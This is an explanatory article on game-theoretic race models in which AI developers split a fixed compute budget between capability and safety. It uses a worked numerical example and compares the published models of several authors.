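# Safety as an opportunity cost within a fixed AI developer budget

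## What a fixed-budget race model assumes

An AI developer has 10 units of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models) to divide between capability and safety. Compute used for capability makes the developer's systems more powerful and improves its chance of finishing ahead of its rivals. Compute used for safety makes a catastrophe less likely if the developer finishes first. If the developer cannot get more compute during the race, each unit it uses for safety is one it cannot use for capability.

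A fixed-budget race model is a mathematical description of several developers, each dividing a fixed budget between safety and capability work while knowing that the others are doing the same. They are usually racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or outdo people across a wide range of mental work. Economists and political scientists use such models to work out when competition reduces safety and what might restore it. Their answers depend heavily on the budget being fixed. A developer that can raise more money, or that owns chips it can't use well for training, faces a different choice and may behave quite differently.

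### The parts of the model

Each developer starts with a fixed budget, B: a stock of money, compute or researcher time that it can divide but cannot enlarge during the race. It puts an amount x into capability and an amount s into safety. Nothing else competes for the stock, so

x + s = B.

The safety share is s/B, so a developer with 10 units that puts 8 into capability (x = 8, s = 2) has a safety share of 20 percent. The equation describes the developer's choice only if the budget is fungible, meaning that units can move freely between the two uses. If a funder or regulator has reserved some units for safety, those units are ring-fenced, and the developer chooses only how to split the rest. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the same constraint to a single lab, with serving customers as a third use, and states that "every unit of compute goes to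 exactly one use".

With n developers in the race, developer i's win probability is its capability spending divided by everyone's:

qᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so spending more improves its odds but doesn't guarantee a win. Two developers that each spend 8 have even odds, while one that spends 8 against a rival's 2 wins four times in five. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the same ratio, but with levels of performance in place of raw spending.

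Safety spending raises the survival probability, σ, which is the chance that no catastrophe follows if that developer wins. A worked example needs a formula for it, and one that Jensen and colleagues use is convenient:

σᵢ = sᵢ / (1 + sᵢ).

If a developer spends nothing on safety and wins, catastrophe is certain. Spending one unit on safety raises the chance of survival to 1/2, two units to 2/3, and three to 3/4, so each unit helps less than the last and no budget makes survival certain. This version simplifies by assuming that only the winner can cause a catastrophe and that a powerful system is no harder to make safe than a weak one. Jensen and colleagues also analyze a case where every developer carries its own independent risk, and they let safety become harder to achieve as performance rises.

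Two quantities describe the stakes. The prize V goes to the winner if no catastrophe follows. The catastrophe loss D falls on every developer, whoever caused the catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also have the harm reach everyone, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of them teach. Developer i's expected payoff is then

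uᵢ = V·qᵢσᵢ − D·(1 − Σⱼ qⱼσⱼ).

The first term is the prize multiplied by the developer's chance of winning it safely. The sum in the second term is the total of every developer's chance of winning safely, so one minus that sum is the chance of a catastrophe from any source. Neither term includes the cost of spending. The developer already has its 10 units and gains nothing by leaving any unused, so it spends them all.

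A set of divisions is a Nash equilibrium if no developer could do better by changing only its own division. The worked example has two developers with B = 10 each, a prize of V = 100 and a catastrophe loss of D = 200. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates.

### Opportunity cost and the shadow price

Suppose both developers put 8 units into capability and 2 into safety. Each wins half the time, and the chance of a catastrophe is one in three whoever wins. If one developer moves a unit from capability to safety, its win probability falls from 8/16 to 7/15, or from 50 to 46.7 percent. The opportunity cost of safety is the chance of winning that a developer gives up by moving one unit this way, here 3.3 percentage points. It depends on how much the rival puts into capability. Against a rival with only 2 units in capability, the same move would lower the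 developer's win probability by 2.2 points.

In exchange, the developer's survival probability rises from 66.7 to 75 percent. Its chance of winning safely, which is the product of the two probabilities, rises slightly from 33.3 to 35 percent, and the overall chance of a catastrophe falls from 33.3 to 29.4 percent. The expected payoff improves from −33.3 to −23.9. A negative payoff need not make the developer quit, because if it stood aside, the rival would win for certain, the one-in-three risk would remain, and the payoff would be −66.7. The division into 8 and 2 is therefore not an equilibrium at these stakes, since each developer can improve its own expected payoff by spending more on safety, even though doing so lowers its chance of winning.

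The shadow price of the budget is what one more unit would be worth to the developer if its rivals did not react. At the 8-and-2 division the answer depends on where the extra unit goes. In capability it would raise the payoff by about 2, and in safety by 12.5. A gap like that means the developer has divided its budget badly, and it gains by moving units towards safety until the last unit is worth the same in both uses. The common value at that point is the shadow price, λ:

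λ = ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ = ∂uᵢ/∂sᵢ.

Nobody charges the price λ, and it may be far above the market price of compute. A developer that could buy compute on a market would keep buying until an extra unit was worth no more than it cost, but a developer with a fixed budget has to stop when its stock runs out. λ can also vary across a developer's resources. Economists call a resource slack if its best alternative use adds little or nothing to the owner's chance of winning, and safety work that uses slack resources has an opportunity cost near zero.

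The shadow price holds rivals' choices fixed, so it cannot be used to predict what happens when every developer's budget grows at once. The useful measure for that is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. If a budget one percent larger brought half a percent more safety spending, the elasticity would be 0.5, and the developer would spend more on safety in total but a smaller share of its budget.

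### Other ways for safety to be costly

In a fixed-budget model, the opportunity cost of safety work is the capability work that the same resources would have supported. While chips are being used to test whether a model deceives its users, they cannot be used to train a stronger model.

In a purchased-input model, developers instead buy as much of an input as they like at a price r. Each developer therefore chooses its total spending, and the model subtracts r(x + s) from its payoff. A unit of safety costs r but doesn't reduce capability, because the developer can always buy another unit of the input at the same price. Jensen and colleagues built a model of this kind, with compute as the input.

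Safety can also lower a system's performance directly, even when the developer moves no resources from performance to safety. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving mode that works only on highways. The restriction makes the car safer but less useful, however much the manufacturer spent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states facing a choice of this sort. Each can deploy the most capable version of a technology that its knowledge allows, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. People in the field often use "safety tax" to mean what a developer gives up by deploying a safe system instead of an equally advanced unsafe one.

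The best-known early model of direct performance loss has no budget. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined n teams, each with a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without disaster. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If no team knows any capability, including its own, lowering its safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth e times the safety level more than losing. But the team also runs an extra risk ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. Two teams with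 e = 1 and μ = 1 therefore choose a safety level of 1/2, which gives an even chance of disaster. The team never divides its resources, although subtracting safety from capability resembles a budget and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret capability as the speed that a team's talent, money and other resources allow when it takes no precautions. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so giving every team the same extra capability would not change the leader's safety.

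One way to tell these kinds of cost apart is to imagine giving a developer more resources. Ten more units of compute loosen a fixed budget and will usually change how the developer divides it. A cheque has no effect in the simplest purchased-input models, because the developer was already buying all the compute that was worth its price. Neither gift restores the usefulness lost when a car is restricted to highways. A real developer may well face all of these costs on one project: chips for testing, a fee to an outside evaluator, and some lost usefulness from the restrictions that the tests recommend. Which cost dominates is an empirical question, and a model that includes only one of them assumes the others don't dominate.

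### Where the idea came from

Researchers around the political scientist Robert Trager developed the vocabulary of dividing resources between safety and performance. Jensen and colleagues credit the trade-off to a February 2021 manuscript by Trager, Eoghan Stafford, Allan Dafoe and Nicholas Emery-Xu. A later version of that work draws the trade-off as a curve, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes as the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A budget could produce such a curve, but the curve does not require one.

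Emery, Park and Trager came closer to a fixed budget in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which describes actors who must find the best allocation of resources between performance and safety. The passage also appears in the journal version, *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). Their formal model, however, still assigns each actor a capability at random and lets it choose a safety level. They objected to two assumptions in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, which they called extreme: that the smallest lead guarantees a win, and that only the winner can do harm. In their own model, a small lead only improves the odds of winning, and the losers' safety also affects the risk. The ratio formula for q meets the first objection, but the survival formula in the worked example does not meet the second, which is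 a reason to treat the example's risk figures with some caution.

In 2023, Jensen and colleagues pointed out that earlier models treated capability as given, whereas real developers have to buy people, chips and other inputs in competitive markets. Their model instead lets developers buy compute and choose how to split it, but developers also choose how much to buy, so the total isn't fixed. In 2026, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues modelled scarcity explicitly, with firms that allocate scarce resources between speed and safety.

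Other work from 2026 shows that scarcity alone does not make a racing developer take resources from safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), several labs each divide their compute among capability research, safety research and customers, but the safety share is fixed, so a lab that races harder takes compute from its customers. Speed is still dangerous because faster research leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before powerful systems arrive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has no safety spending at all. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety progresses at a rate that neither controls. The danger depends on how far the leading firm has moved ahead of safety progress, so greater safety requires slower advances.

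### What stays fixed, and for how long

Whether a budget is fixed depends on how long the race lasts. Over a few months, a developer mostly has to work with the chips it has installed, the electricity its sites can draw and the experienced researchers it already employs. A newly contracted data centre would not have machines running in that time. Money may be less fixed, since a developer with willing investors may raise more within weeks. But if the new money cannot buy working chips until much later, compute is still the binding constraint.

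Most of these limits loosen over several years. Developers can build data centres, order chips in advance and train new staff, so the purchased-input model begins to look like the better description. Jensen and colleagues argue that physical capital accumulates more readily than labour after a change in price, which is one reason they model compute and leave researchers out. If they are right, a fixed budget of skilled researcher time is plausible for longer than a fixed budget of chips, at least where the skills take years to acquire.

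A fixed budget can still grow over time. In both of Gan's models, installed compute doubles every six months throughout the race by assumption, whatever the lab does, and the lab controls only the shares. A safety share of 5 percent therefore provides twice as much compute after six months as at the start, but at any date an extra unit for safety has to come out of some other use. The opportunity cost requires only that the developer cannot raise the total at the moment it divides it. A race of several years can meet that condition even if every developer grows quickly, provided that growth follows from orders placed long before and cannot speed up when a rival pulls ahead.

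## How a developer divides the budget when rivals do the same

A developer with a fixed budget must decide how much to spend on capability while its rivals make the same decision. The simplest version of the problem leaves out the catastrophe loss (D = 0), so a developer cares only about winning safely. Its payoff is the prize multiplied by qσ, where q is its probability of winning and σ is its probability of survival. The derivation and figures below are a worked illustration, not a published result. Jensen and colleagues also let developers choose their total spending, and had to compute the equilibria numerically. Fixing the budget makes the problem simple enough to solve by hand.

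### The condition for the best split

Suppose the rivals together put Y units into capability. A developer that puts in x wins with probability q = x/(x + Y). A little more capability spending raises q at the rate Y/(x + Y)² per unit. Dividing by q turns this into a proportional gain:

(∂q/∂x)/q = Y/(x(x + Y)) = (1 − q)/x.

The gain is large for a developer that has spent little and has poor odds, and small for one that is already likely to win.

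The extra capability spending comes out of safety, so the survival probability falls. If σ′(s) is the slope of the survival curve, the proportional loss per unit is σ′(s)/σ(s). The payoff is a product, so a small percentage gain in one factor exactly offsets an equal percentage loss in the other. The developer should therefore move units into capability as long as the proportional gain in win probability exceeds the proportional loss in survival, and stop when

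(1 − q)/x = σ′(s)/σ(s).

There is only one such point. As units move into capability, the gain from the next one shrinks and the loss grows.

With n identical developers, each wins with probability 1/n, and the condition becomes

(n − 1)/(n x) = σ′(s)/σ(s).

For the survival formula σ = s/(1 + s), the right-hand side is 1/(s(1 + s)). At the earlier division of 8 units for capability and 2 for safety, shifting budget from safety to capability would raise the win probability at a rate of 6.25 percent per unit and lower survival at a rate of 16.7 percent per unit, so both developers are spending too little on safety.

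### Two developers, five, and very many

Putting x = 10 − s into the condition for two developers gives s(1 + s) = 2(10 − s), so s = 3.22. Each developer puts 32 percent of its budget into safety, and the chance that no catastrophe follows is 76 percent. Each one's chance of winning safely is 38.1 percent. Neither has a reason to change its split, because moving a unit from safety to capability would lower its own chance to 36.8 percent, and moving a unit the other way would lower it to 37.2 percent.

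The table shows how the division changes with more developers, each still with its own 10 units.

| Developers | (n − 1)/n | Safety spending | Safety share | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.22 | 32% | 76% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.82 | 28% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.59 | 26% | 72% |
| Very many | 1 | 2.32 | 23% | 70% |

Going from one developer to two lowers the probability of survival by 15 percentage points, and going from two to an unlimited number lowers it by only about 6 more. An extra rival makes it less likely that a small addition to capability changes who wins, which weakens the case for spending on capability. But it also makes the developer's own spending on safety less likely to matter, because its system is less likely to arrive first. The two effects nearly cancel once there are several developers.

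In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety falls towards zero as teams join if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because the boost to a team's odds from cutting safety doesn't shrink. But extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

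Gan finds a much steeper effect in a model where, as here, each new lab brings its own compute. Two racing labs put 11 percent of their compute into capability research, three put in 50 percent, and four hit the 95 percent ceiling. The probability of catastrophe goes from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. But that compute comes from customers, not from safety, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that three labs choose exactly 50 percent. The figures show how sensitive a race can be to the number of entrants, and they shouldn't be read as forecasts. (In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues entrants instead divide a fixed industry pool, which is a different experiment.)

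### Why a lone developer spends nothing on capability

With no rivals, q equals 1 for any capability spending above zero. (The ratio formula is undefined at exactly zero.) Spending more than a trace on capability is wasted, so the developer puts almost all 10 units into safety and survives with a probability of about 10/11.

No real developer would behave like this, because in the example capability is useful only for taking the prize from a rival. A more capable system earns no more than a weak one, arriving early is worth no more than arriving late, and the project cannot fail. The example can therefore show how rivalry pulls resources away from safety, but not how much capability work is worth doing for other reasons.

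The missing value is easy to restore. The 2018 forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* considers a lone developer with a deadline. If the developer misses it, the world carries on as before, so how hard the developer should try to meet it depends on how good that outcome is. If people would probably handle the technology more wisely later, waiting may be worth more than succeeding now, in which case the developer should do only safety research. If the present is an unusually stable time to build the technology, the developer has a reason to try to meet the deadline.

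The running example can include failure as a rival with 2 units in capability. If failing is worth nothing to the developer, the developer puts 5.75 units into capability and 4.25 into safety, and has an 81 percent chance of surviving if it succeeds. The 2 units are arbitrary, but the result shows how much the lone developer's perfect caution depended on assuming that it couldn't fail.

### When the safety share does not depend on the budget

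Under the survival formula in the running example, a one percent increase in safety spending raises survival by 1/(1 + s) percent, where s is the amount spent on safety. This elasticity falls as spending rises, from 1/2 when a developer spends one unit to 1/6 when it spends five.

Suppose instead that survival is proportional to sᵃ, where a is a positive constant and the scale is low enough that the probability never exceeds 1. The elasticity is then a at every level of spending, and σ′(s)/σ(s) = a/s. Substituting this into the condition gives s/x = an/(n − 1), and since x + s = B,

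s/B = an/(an + n − 1).

The share of the budget that developers put into safety does not depend on the budget's size, so developers with 10 units choose the same share as developers with 10,000. If a = 1/2, so that quadrupling safety spending doubles the chance of survival, two developers each put 50 percent into safety, five put in 38 percent, and very many put in 33 percent. If a = 1, the share is 67 percent for two developers and falls towards 50 percent as the number of developers grows.

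Those shares are well above the ones in the table, though the rivalry is the same. A fixed-budget model's estimate of how much competing developers will spend on safety depends mostly on how quickly safety work is assumed to run into diminishing returns. Adding a rival lowers the share under both formulas, so that finding is more robust than any of the percentages.

### What the prize and the catastrophe loss do

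When D = 0, a larger prize does not make developers more reckless, because it does not change the best way to divide the budget. The payoff is V·qσ, so multiplying V by a thousand multiplies the value of every possible division by a thousand. A larger prize makes winning more attractive, but it also increases the loss from a catastrophe, which destroys the prize.

Bova and colleagues report a similar result in their study of a windfall clause, under which the winner pledges part of its profits to good causes. Scaling the payoffs of winners and losers by the same factor does not change their safety choices, but narrowing the gap between winning and losing raises safety. In the running example, if the winner had to give a quarter of the prize to the loser, two developers would each raise their safety spending from 3.22 to 3.83 units, whatever the size of the prize.

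The prize starts to matter once a catastrophe also costs each developer D. Moving a unit into safety now protects the developer from losing both the prize and D if it wins. Moving a unit into capability still gains it only a better chance at V. It also takes some chance of winning away from rivals, but since those rivals are exactly as safe, the overall chance of catastrophe doesn't change. The condition becomes

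(n − 1)/(n x) = (1 + D/V)·σ′(s)/σ(s).

Only the ratio of D to V matters. With the stakes introduced earlier, V = 100 and D = 200, the right-hand side triples. Two developers each split their budget evenly, with 5 units for each use, and survival rises to 83 percent. With five developers, each puts 4.19 units into safety, and with very many, each puts in 3.83.

With the same catastrophe loss, a prize of 1,000 would lower the two developers' safety spending to 3.49 units, and a prize of 20 would raise it to 7.27. However large the prize, spending never falls below 3.22, the amount developers would spend if the only harm they considered was losing the prize. This floor depends on the assumption that the winner loses its prize in a catastrophe. A developer that expected to keep its profits after causing a catastrophe would have less reason to spend on safety than any developer in this model.

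### When a losing developer can also cause the catastrophe

So far only the winner's safety has mattered. If any developer in the race can cause a catastrophe, adding developers may have the opposite effect. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which each player chooses how tightly to restrict its version of a risky technology. Looser restrictions make a player stronger in the contest, but a catastrophe occurs if the least restricted version crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance. The players have no budget, and the only drawback of restraint is a weaker position in the contest.

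In Polborn's model, the most dangerous number of competitors is usually two. With a third player, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide the contest, so each player gains less by loosening its restrictions. The harm from loosening them shrinks by less, because a catastrophe hits the player that loosened them whether or not it would have won. Under Polborn's equilibrium condition, three players are more careful than two if even the player keenest to win values winning less than avoiding the catastrophe. All the players end up with the same restrictions, since a player more cautious than its rivals gives up strength without reducing the risk. For the same reason, complete recklessness is always a possible equilibrium.

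If the running example follows the main case in Jensen and colleagues, every developer carries its own independent risk, so losers can also do harm. The multiplier 1 + D/V then becomes 1 + nD/V, because each developer's safety now protects it from the catastrophe loss in every race, not only in the one in n that it wins. With V = 100 and D = 200, two developers each put 5.91 units into safety, and five each put in 6.48. Each developer spends more on safety when there are more of them, as in Polborn's model. But the chance that all of them avoid a catastrophe falls from 73 to 49 percent, because five developers could cause one instead of two.

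Gan finds the same split when each added lab brings a fixed hazard of its own. Capability research can fall as labs join, but total risk rises in every case Gan calculates. The claim that more competitors make the race more dangerous therefore holds up better for overall risk than for how each developer divides its budget. Polborn's model is the exception on both counts, because the least safe technology alone determines the risk and more developers don't add further chances of disaster.

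### Testing a rule for when capability pays

The 2018 forum post also looks at two players dividing fixed resources, and it asks when moving funds from safety to capability raises a player's expected payoff. It gives a catastrophe the value 0, the player's own safe win the value a, and a rival's safe win the smaller value b. Write α for b/a, and β for the rival's survival probability divided by the player's own. The post's rule is to move funds to capability only if

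(proportional fall in survival)/(proportional rise in win probability) < 1 − αβ.

The right-hand side is the fraction of expected value that the player loses if the rival wins instead.

The rule agrees with the condition derived above. Adding D to every outcome in the running example changes no decision and makes a catastrophe worth 0, a rival's safe win D, and one's own safe win V + D, so α = D/(V + D). Identical developers have β = 1, so the right-hand side is V/(V + D). Under the rearranged rule, a developer adds capability while the proportional gain in win probability is more than 1 + D/V times the proportional loss in survival. With V = 100 and D = 200, the threshold for the ratio of loss to gain is one third. At the division into 8 and 2, the ratio is 2.67, far too high to justify more capability. At 5 and 5, it is 3.3 percent over 10 percent, which equals the threshold.

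The rule also covers rivals who differ. A player facing a safer rival should shift towards safety only if αβ is larger than 1, whereas *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* says that a player facing a much safer rival should do so because β is larger than 1. At the stakes above, α is two thirds, so the rival must be more than one and a half times as likely as the developer to avoid catastrophe. If D = 0, α is zero, and no amount of caution by a rival gives a developer a reason to shift towards safety.

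For a reckless rival, the post assumes that as a player shifts its allocation to match the rival's, its win probability rises linearly to one half and its survival probability falls linearly to the rival's level. If the player values a rival's safe win as highly as its own, it should add capability only while its win probability is below one quarter. This threshold reflects a commenter's correction of an algebra error in the original answer, which the writer accepted.

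That figure depends on the lines being straight. Suppose a rival in the running example puts 9 units into capability and 1 into safety. A developer that doesn't mind who wins, as long as the win is safe, does best by putting 5.6 units into capability, which gives it a 38 percent chance of winning. It spends this much, more than half its budget, purely to try to keep the reckless rival from winning.

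The post's title comes from its comparison with a harsher model, in which whoever spends more on capability is certain to win. A developer that is level with its rival can then turn an even chance into a certain win by spending slightly more on capability, giving up almost no safety. The rival can do the same. In the running example, this would continue until both developers had put all 10 units into capability and catastrophe was certain, even if they dreaded it. Under the ratio formula, spending slightly more no longer causes such a jump in the chance of winning, so safety does not collapse completely.

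How far safety falls in between depends on how decisive a lead is. Suppose the odds of winning equal the ratio of the developers' capability spending, raised to the fifth power. A developer that spends 10 percent more then has odds of about 1.6 to 1. Two developers with D = 0 each spend only 1.42 units on safety, and survival drops to 59 percent. Polborn likewise finds that a decisive enough contest makes every player drop its restrictions, even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe. The post's claim that the incentives need not be terrible is right, but it depends on the assumption that a small lead gives only a small advantage.

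### Why everyone would prefer to move together

At the equilibrium with V = 100 and D = 200, both developers put 5 units into safety and each has an expected payoff of 8.3. If both moved one more unit from capability to safety, each would still win half the time because their cuts in capability would cancel out. The chance of survival would rise from 83 to 86 percent, and each payoff would rise to 14.3.

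Neither developer will move from 5 units to 6 alone, because its payoff would fall to 6.9 while its rival's rose to 15.1. A promise to move together would not hold by itself either, because once both are at 6, either could gain by returning to 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did.

A developer that could commit to a level of safety would do somewhat better. If it committed to 6 units, its rival's best reply would be 5.24 units instead of 5, because the rival would have a more comfortable lead in capability and less to fear from losing to a safer developer. That response is enough to raise the committed developer's payoff to 8.7, slightly above where it began, and the rival's to 15.2. UChicago Harris describes a similar result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a credible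 commitment to safety by one firm should lead competitors to slow down too and can leave all of them better off. It also gives this as a reason firms might sincerely support rules that bind the whole industry.

Rivals may respond to one lab's restraint by speeding up. In Gan's model of three labs, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up.

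Gan also separates two reasons labs don't slow down without a common rule. Three labs acting together would accept another month of delay if it lowered cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the race) by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for the wait. A racing lab would require a reduction of about 0.083. Of the difference, 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and the other 0.075 because delay improves its rivals' odds of winning. In Gan's scenario, which assumes that full speed is extremely dangerous and that safety knowledge builds up steadily with time, a common rule would lengthen the race from 18 months to 69 and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent.

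In the running example, the contest explains the whole gap. If the prize were awarded by lottery, capability spending would gain a developer nothing, and each developer would put its whole budget into safety without any agreement. Developers choosing jointly would do the same, for the reason a lone developer does, so the example can't be used to work out how far a sensible agreement should go. In Gan's model, labs under a common rule still do some capability research, because they lose something by waiting.

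These calculations all assume that developers choose once. If developers can watch one another and respond, restraint may hold without a binding rule, since each knows that abandoning it will restart the race. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a higher risk of disaster, faster safety progress and more patience all make joint restraint easier to sustain. But racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, so two firms that would both prefer to slow down can still end up racing because each expects the other to race.

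## What a larger budget does to equilibrium safety

If both developers in the running example receive ten times as much compute, the race may or may not become safer. The answer depends partly on whether "safer" refers to safety spending, the safety share, or the survival probability, which can move in different directions.

With the original survival formula, σ = s/(1 + s), and no catastrophe loss (D = 0), two developers settle where s(1 + s) = 2(B − s). Solving for s gives

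s = (√(9 + 8B) − 3)/2.

A developer with a budget of 1 puts 0.56 units into safety, one with 10 puts in 3.22, and one with 100 puts in 12.7. Safety spending rises about 23-fold while the budget rises a hundredfold, so the safety share falls from 56 percent to 32 and then to 13. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe still rises from 36 percent to 76 and then to 93, so a falling safety share does not by itself show that developers are becoming more reckless.

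Safety's share of the budget falls as the budget grows because safety work has diminishing returns, while a one percent increase in capability spending raises the win probability of one of two equal developers by half a percent, however much both already spend. The elasticity of safety spending with respect to the budget is 0.86 at a budget of 1, 0.66 at 10 and 0.55 at 100, and it approaches one half. Adding the catastrophe loss raises all the shares, but they still fall as the budget grows. With V = 100 and D = 200, the shares at those three budgets are 77, 50 and 21 percent, and the survival probabilities are 44, 83 and 96 percent.

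### When stronger systems are harder to make safe

In that calculation a unit of safety work gives the same protection to a weak system as to a powerful one. A more cautious assumption is that danger grows with capability. It is easiest to write in terms of the odds of survival, σ/(1 − σ), which equal s in the original formula. Let the odds instead be

σ/(1 − σ) = s/x^θ,

where θ measures how fast danger grows. If θ = 0, the original formula returns. If θ = 1, doubling capability spending halves the odds of survival unless safety spending doubles too. If θ = 2, doubling it cuts the odds to a quarter.

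The table gives the equilibrium for two developers with D = 0.

| Budget of each | Share, θ = 0 | Survival, θ = 0 | Share, θ = 1 | Survival, θ = 1 | Share, θ = 2 | Survival, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 36% | 67% | 67% | 62% | 81% |
| 10 | 32% | 76% | 67% | 67% | 84% | 77% |
| 100 | 13% | 93% | 67% | 67% | 94% | 76% |

(The columns should be read downwards. Comparing survival across values of θ means little, because the size of a "unit" is arbitrary and x^θ depends on it.)

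With θ = 2, developers with a budget of 100 each spend more than 94 units on safety, about 150 times as much as developers with a budget of 1. They also spend a larger share of their budget on safety, but their systems are still slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

### The rule for which way survival moves

A more general version has three parameters. Capability spending of x produces performance x^β, and a developer's win probability is its share of total performance. Safety spending of s produces protection s^α, and danger rises with performance to the power θ. The odds of survival, O, are then

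O = s^α · x^(−θβ).

Moving a unit from safety to capability raises the win probability at the proportional rate β(1 − q)/x. It lowers the odds of survival twice over, at the rate α/s because protection falls and at the rate θβ/x because the system is more dangerous. A one percent fall in the odds lowers the survival probability itself by 1 − σ percent. With D = 0 the developer is content with its split when

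β(1 − q)/x = (1 − σ)(α/s + θβ/x).

With n identical developers q is 1/n, and 1 − σ is 1/(1 + O). Multiplying through by x and rearranging gives

O = nθ/(n − 1) − 1 + [nα/((n − 1)β)] · (x/s).

Only x/s, the ratio of capability spending to safety spending, varies on the right-hand side. So as budgets change, survival rises with x/s and falls when the safety share rises. In this family of models, a rising safety share is a sign that the race is getting more dangerous.

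Suppose every budget grows by one percent and nobody changes its shares. Both s and x grow by one percent, so the odds of survival change by α − θβ percent. If α > θβ, the odds are now higher than the equation requires at the old x/s, so developers move resources into capability. This raises x/s and lowers O until the equation holds again, at a higher x/s than before the budget grew and therefore at higher odds. If α < θβ, the opposite happens, and both x/s and the odds end up lower. So when the split is interior, meaning that developers fund both uses and can shift freely between them, survival rises with the budget exactly when α > θβ. If α = θβ, neither survival nor the share changes, as in the columns for θ = 1.

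When D = 0 and there are at least two developers, each developer always spends on both safety and capability, since it cannot win without capability or survive without safety. If a regulator required more safety spending than developers would choose, and kept that requirement fixed as budgets grew, all the extra resources would go to capability for as long as the requirement was binding. Survival would then fall for any θ above zero.

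Whether α exceeds θβ depends on how quickly safety work runs out of good ideas, how well extra compute turns into performance, and how much harder powerful systems are to control, not on the race itself. Gan's takeoff model assumes a pessimistic answer. In it, the speed of capability research depends on the amount of compute used for it, while the speed of safety learning depends only on safety's share of compute. Quadrupling that share makes safety learning 1.5 times as fast, but quadrupling total compute at unchanged shares doubles the speed of capability research without speeding up safety learning.

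### Developers' own adjustments dampen the effect

A larger budget would affect survival much more if developers kept their shares constant. When θ = 2 and budgets rise from 10 to 100, survival would fall from 77 to 25 percent if the safety share stayed at 84 percent. Developers instead raise the share to 94 percent, and survival falls by about one percentage point. Their adjustment also shrinks the gain when a larger budget improves survival. With θ = 0, survival would rise from 76 to 97 percent if the safety share stayed at 32 percent, but developers put a larger share into racing and survival reaches only 93 percent.

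The size of the dampening follows from the two expressions for O. Write k for (αx + θβs)/B, which is how strongly the odds fall when x/s rises by one percent with the budget held constant. Write w for the share of O that comes from the last term of the equilibrium equation (the one containing x/s). A one percent larger budget then changes the odds of survival by

(α − θβ) · w/(w + k) percent.

The fraction is always between 0 and 1, so rebalancing never reverses the effect. At a budget of 10, it is 0.66 with θ = 0 and 0.06 with θ = 2, which is why survival hardly changes down the θ = 2 column. Under the equation, the odds for θ = 2 with two developers never fall below 3, or 75 percent survival, however large the budgets become. With very many developers, the floor is 50 percent.

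This is only partly reassuring. The developers protect themselves because they would lose the prize in a catastrophe, and because this calculation assumes they know θ. A developer that believed θ was 0 when it was really 2 would cut its safety share as its budget grew, and nothing would offset the resulting fall in safety.

### Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on resources and arrival

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a May 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, gives the fullest treatment of budget size in a race. In their model, spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. Gan describes the model as static, since each firm divides its budget only once.

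Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that fragmentation, in which more firms divide a fixed industry pool of resources, raises both total speed and conditional doom risk, the risk of doom once somebody has reached AGI. They also report a critical market size, measured in number of firms, above which the firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative but they race anyway.

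They find that more resources per firm always bring expected arrival forward, but the effect on conditional doom risk changes sign at the critical market size. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago says in its summary of the paper that additional resources may improve safety when there are fewer players.

The running example has something like a critical size. At V = 100 and D = 200, with 10 units per developer, the equilibrium payoff is 8.3 with two developers and −9.1 with three. None of the three would gain by dropping out, because the other two would keep racing and its payoff would fall to −36.4. Dziuda gives the same explanation in the Harris summary, saying that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they are in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

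*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further with a model of when to deploy. In that model, the risk of catastrophe affects every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out of the condition that determines timing, and a worse catastrophe deters no one from deploying. In the running example, the risk cancels only partly, so a larger D still makes developers more careful.

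The change of sign does not occur in the running example. Somebody always wins in it, so more speed changes who wins without making AGI more likely to arrive.

### Why the sign could change

A small variant of the example does reproduce the published pattern. The variant is an illustration, and the paper's proof may use a different argument.

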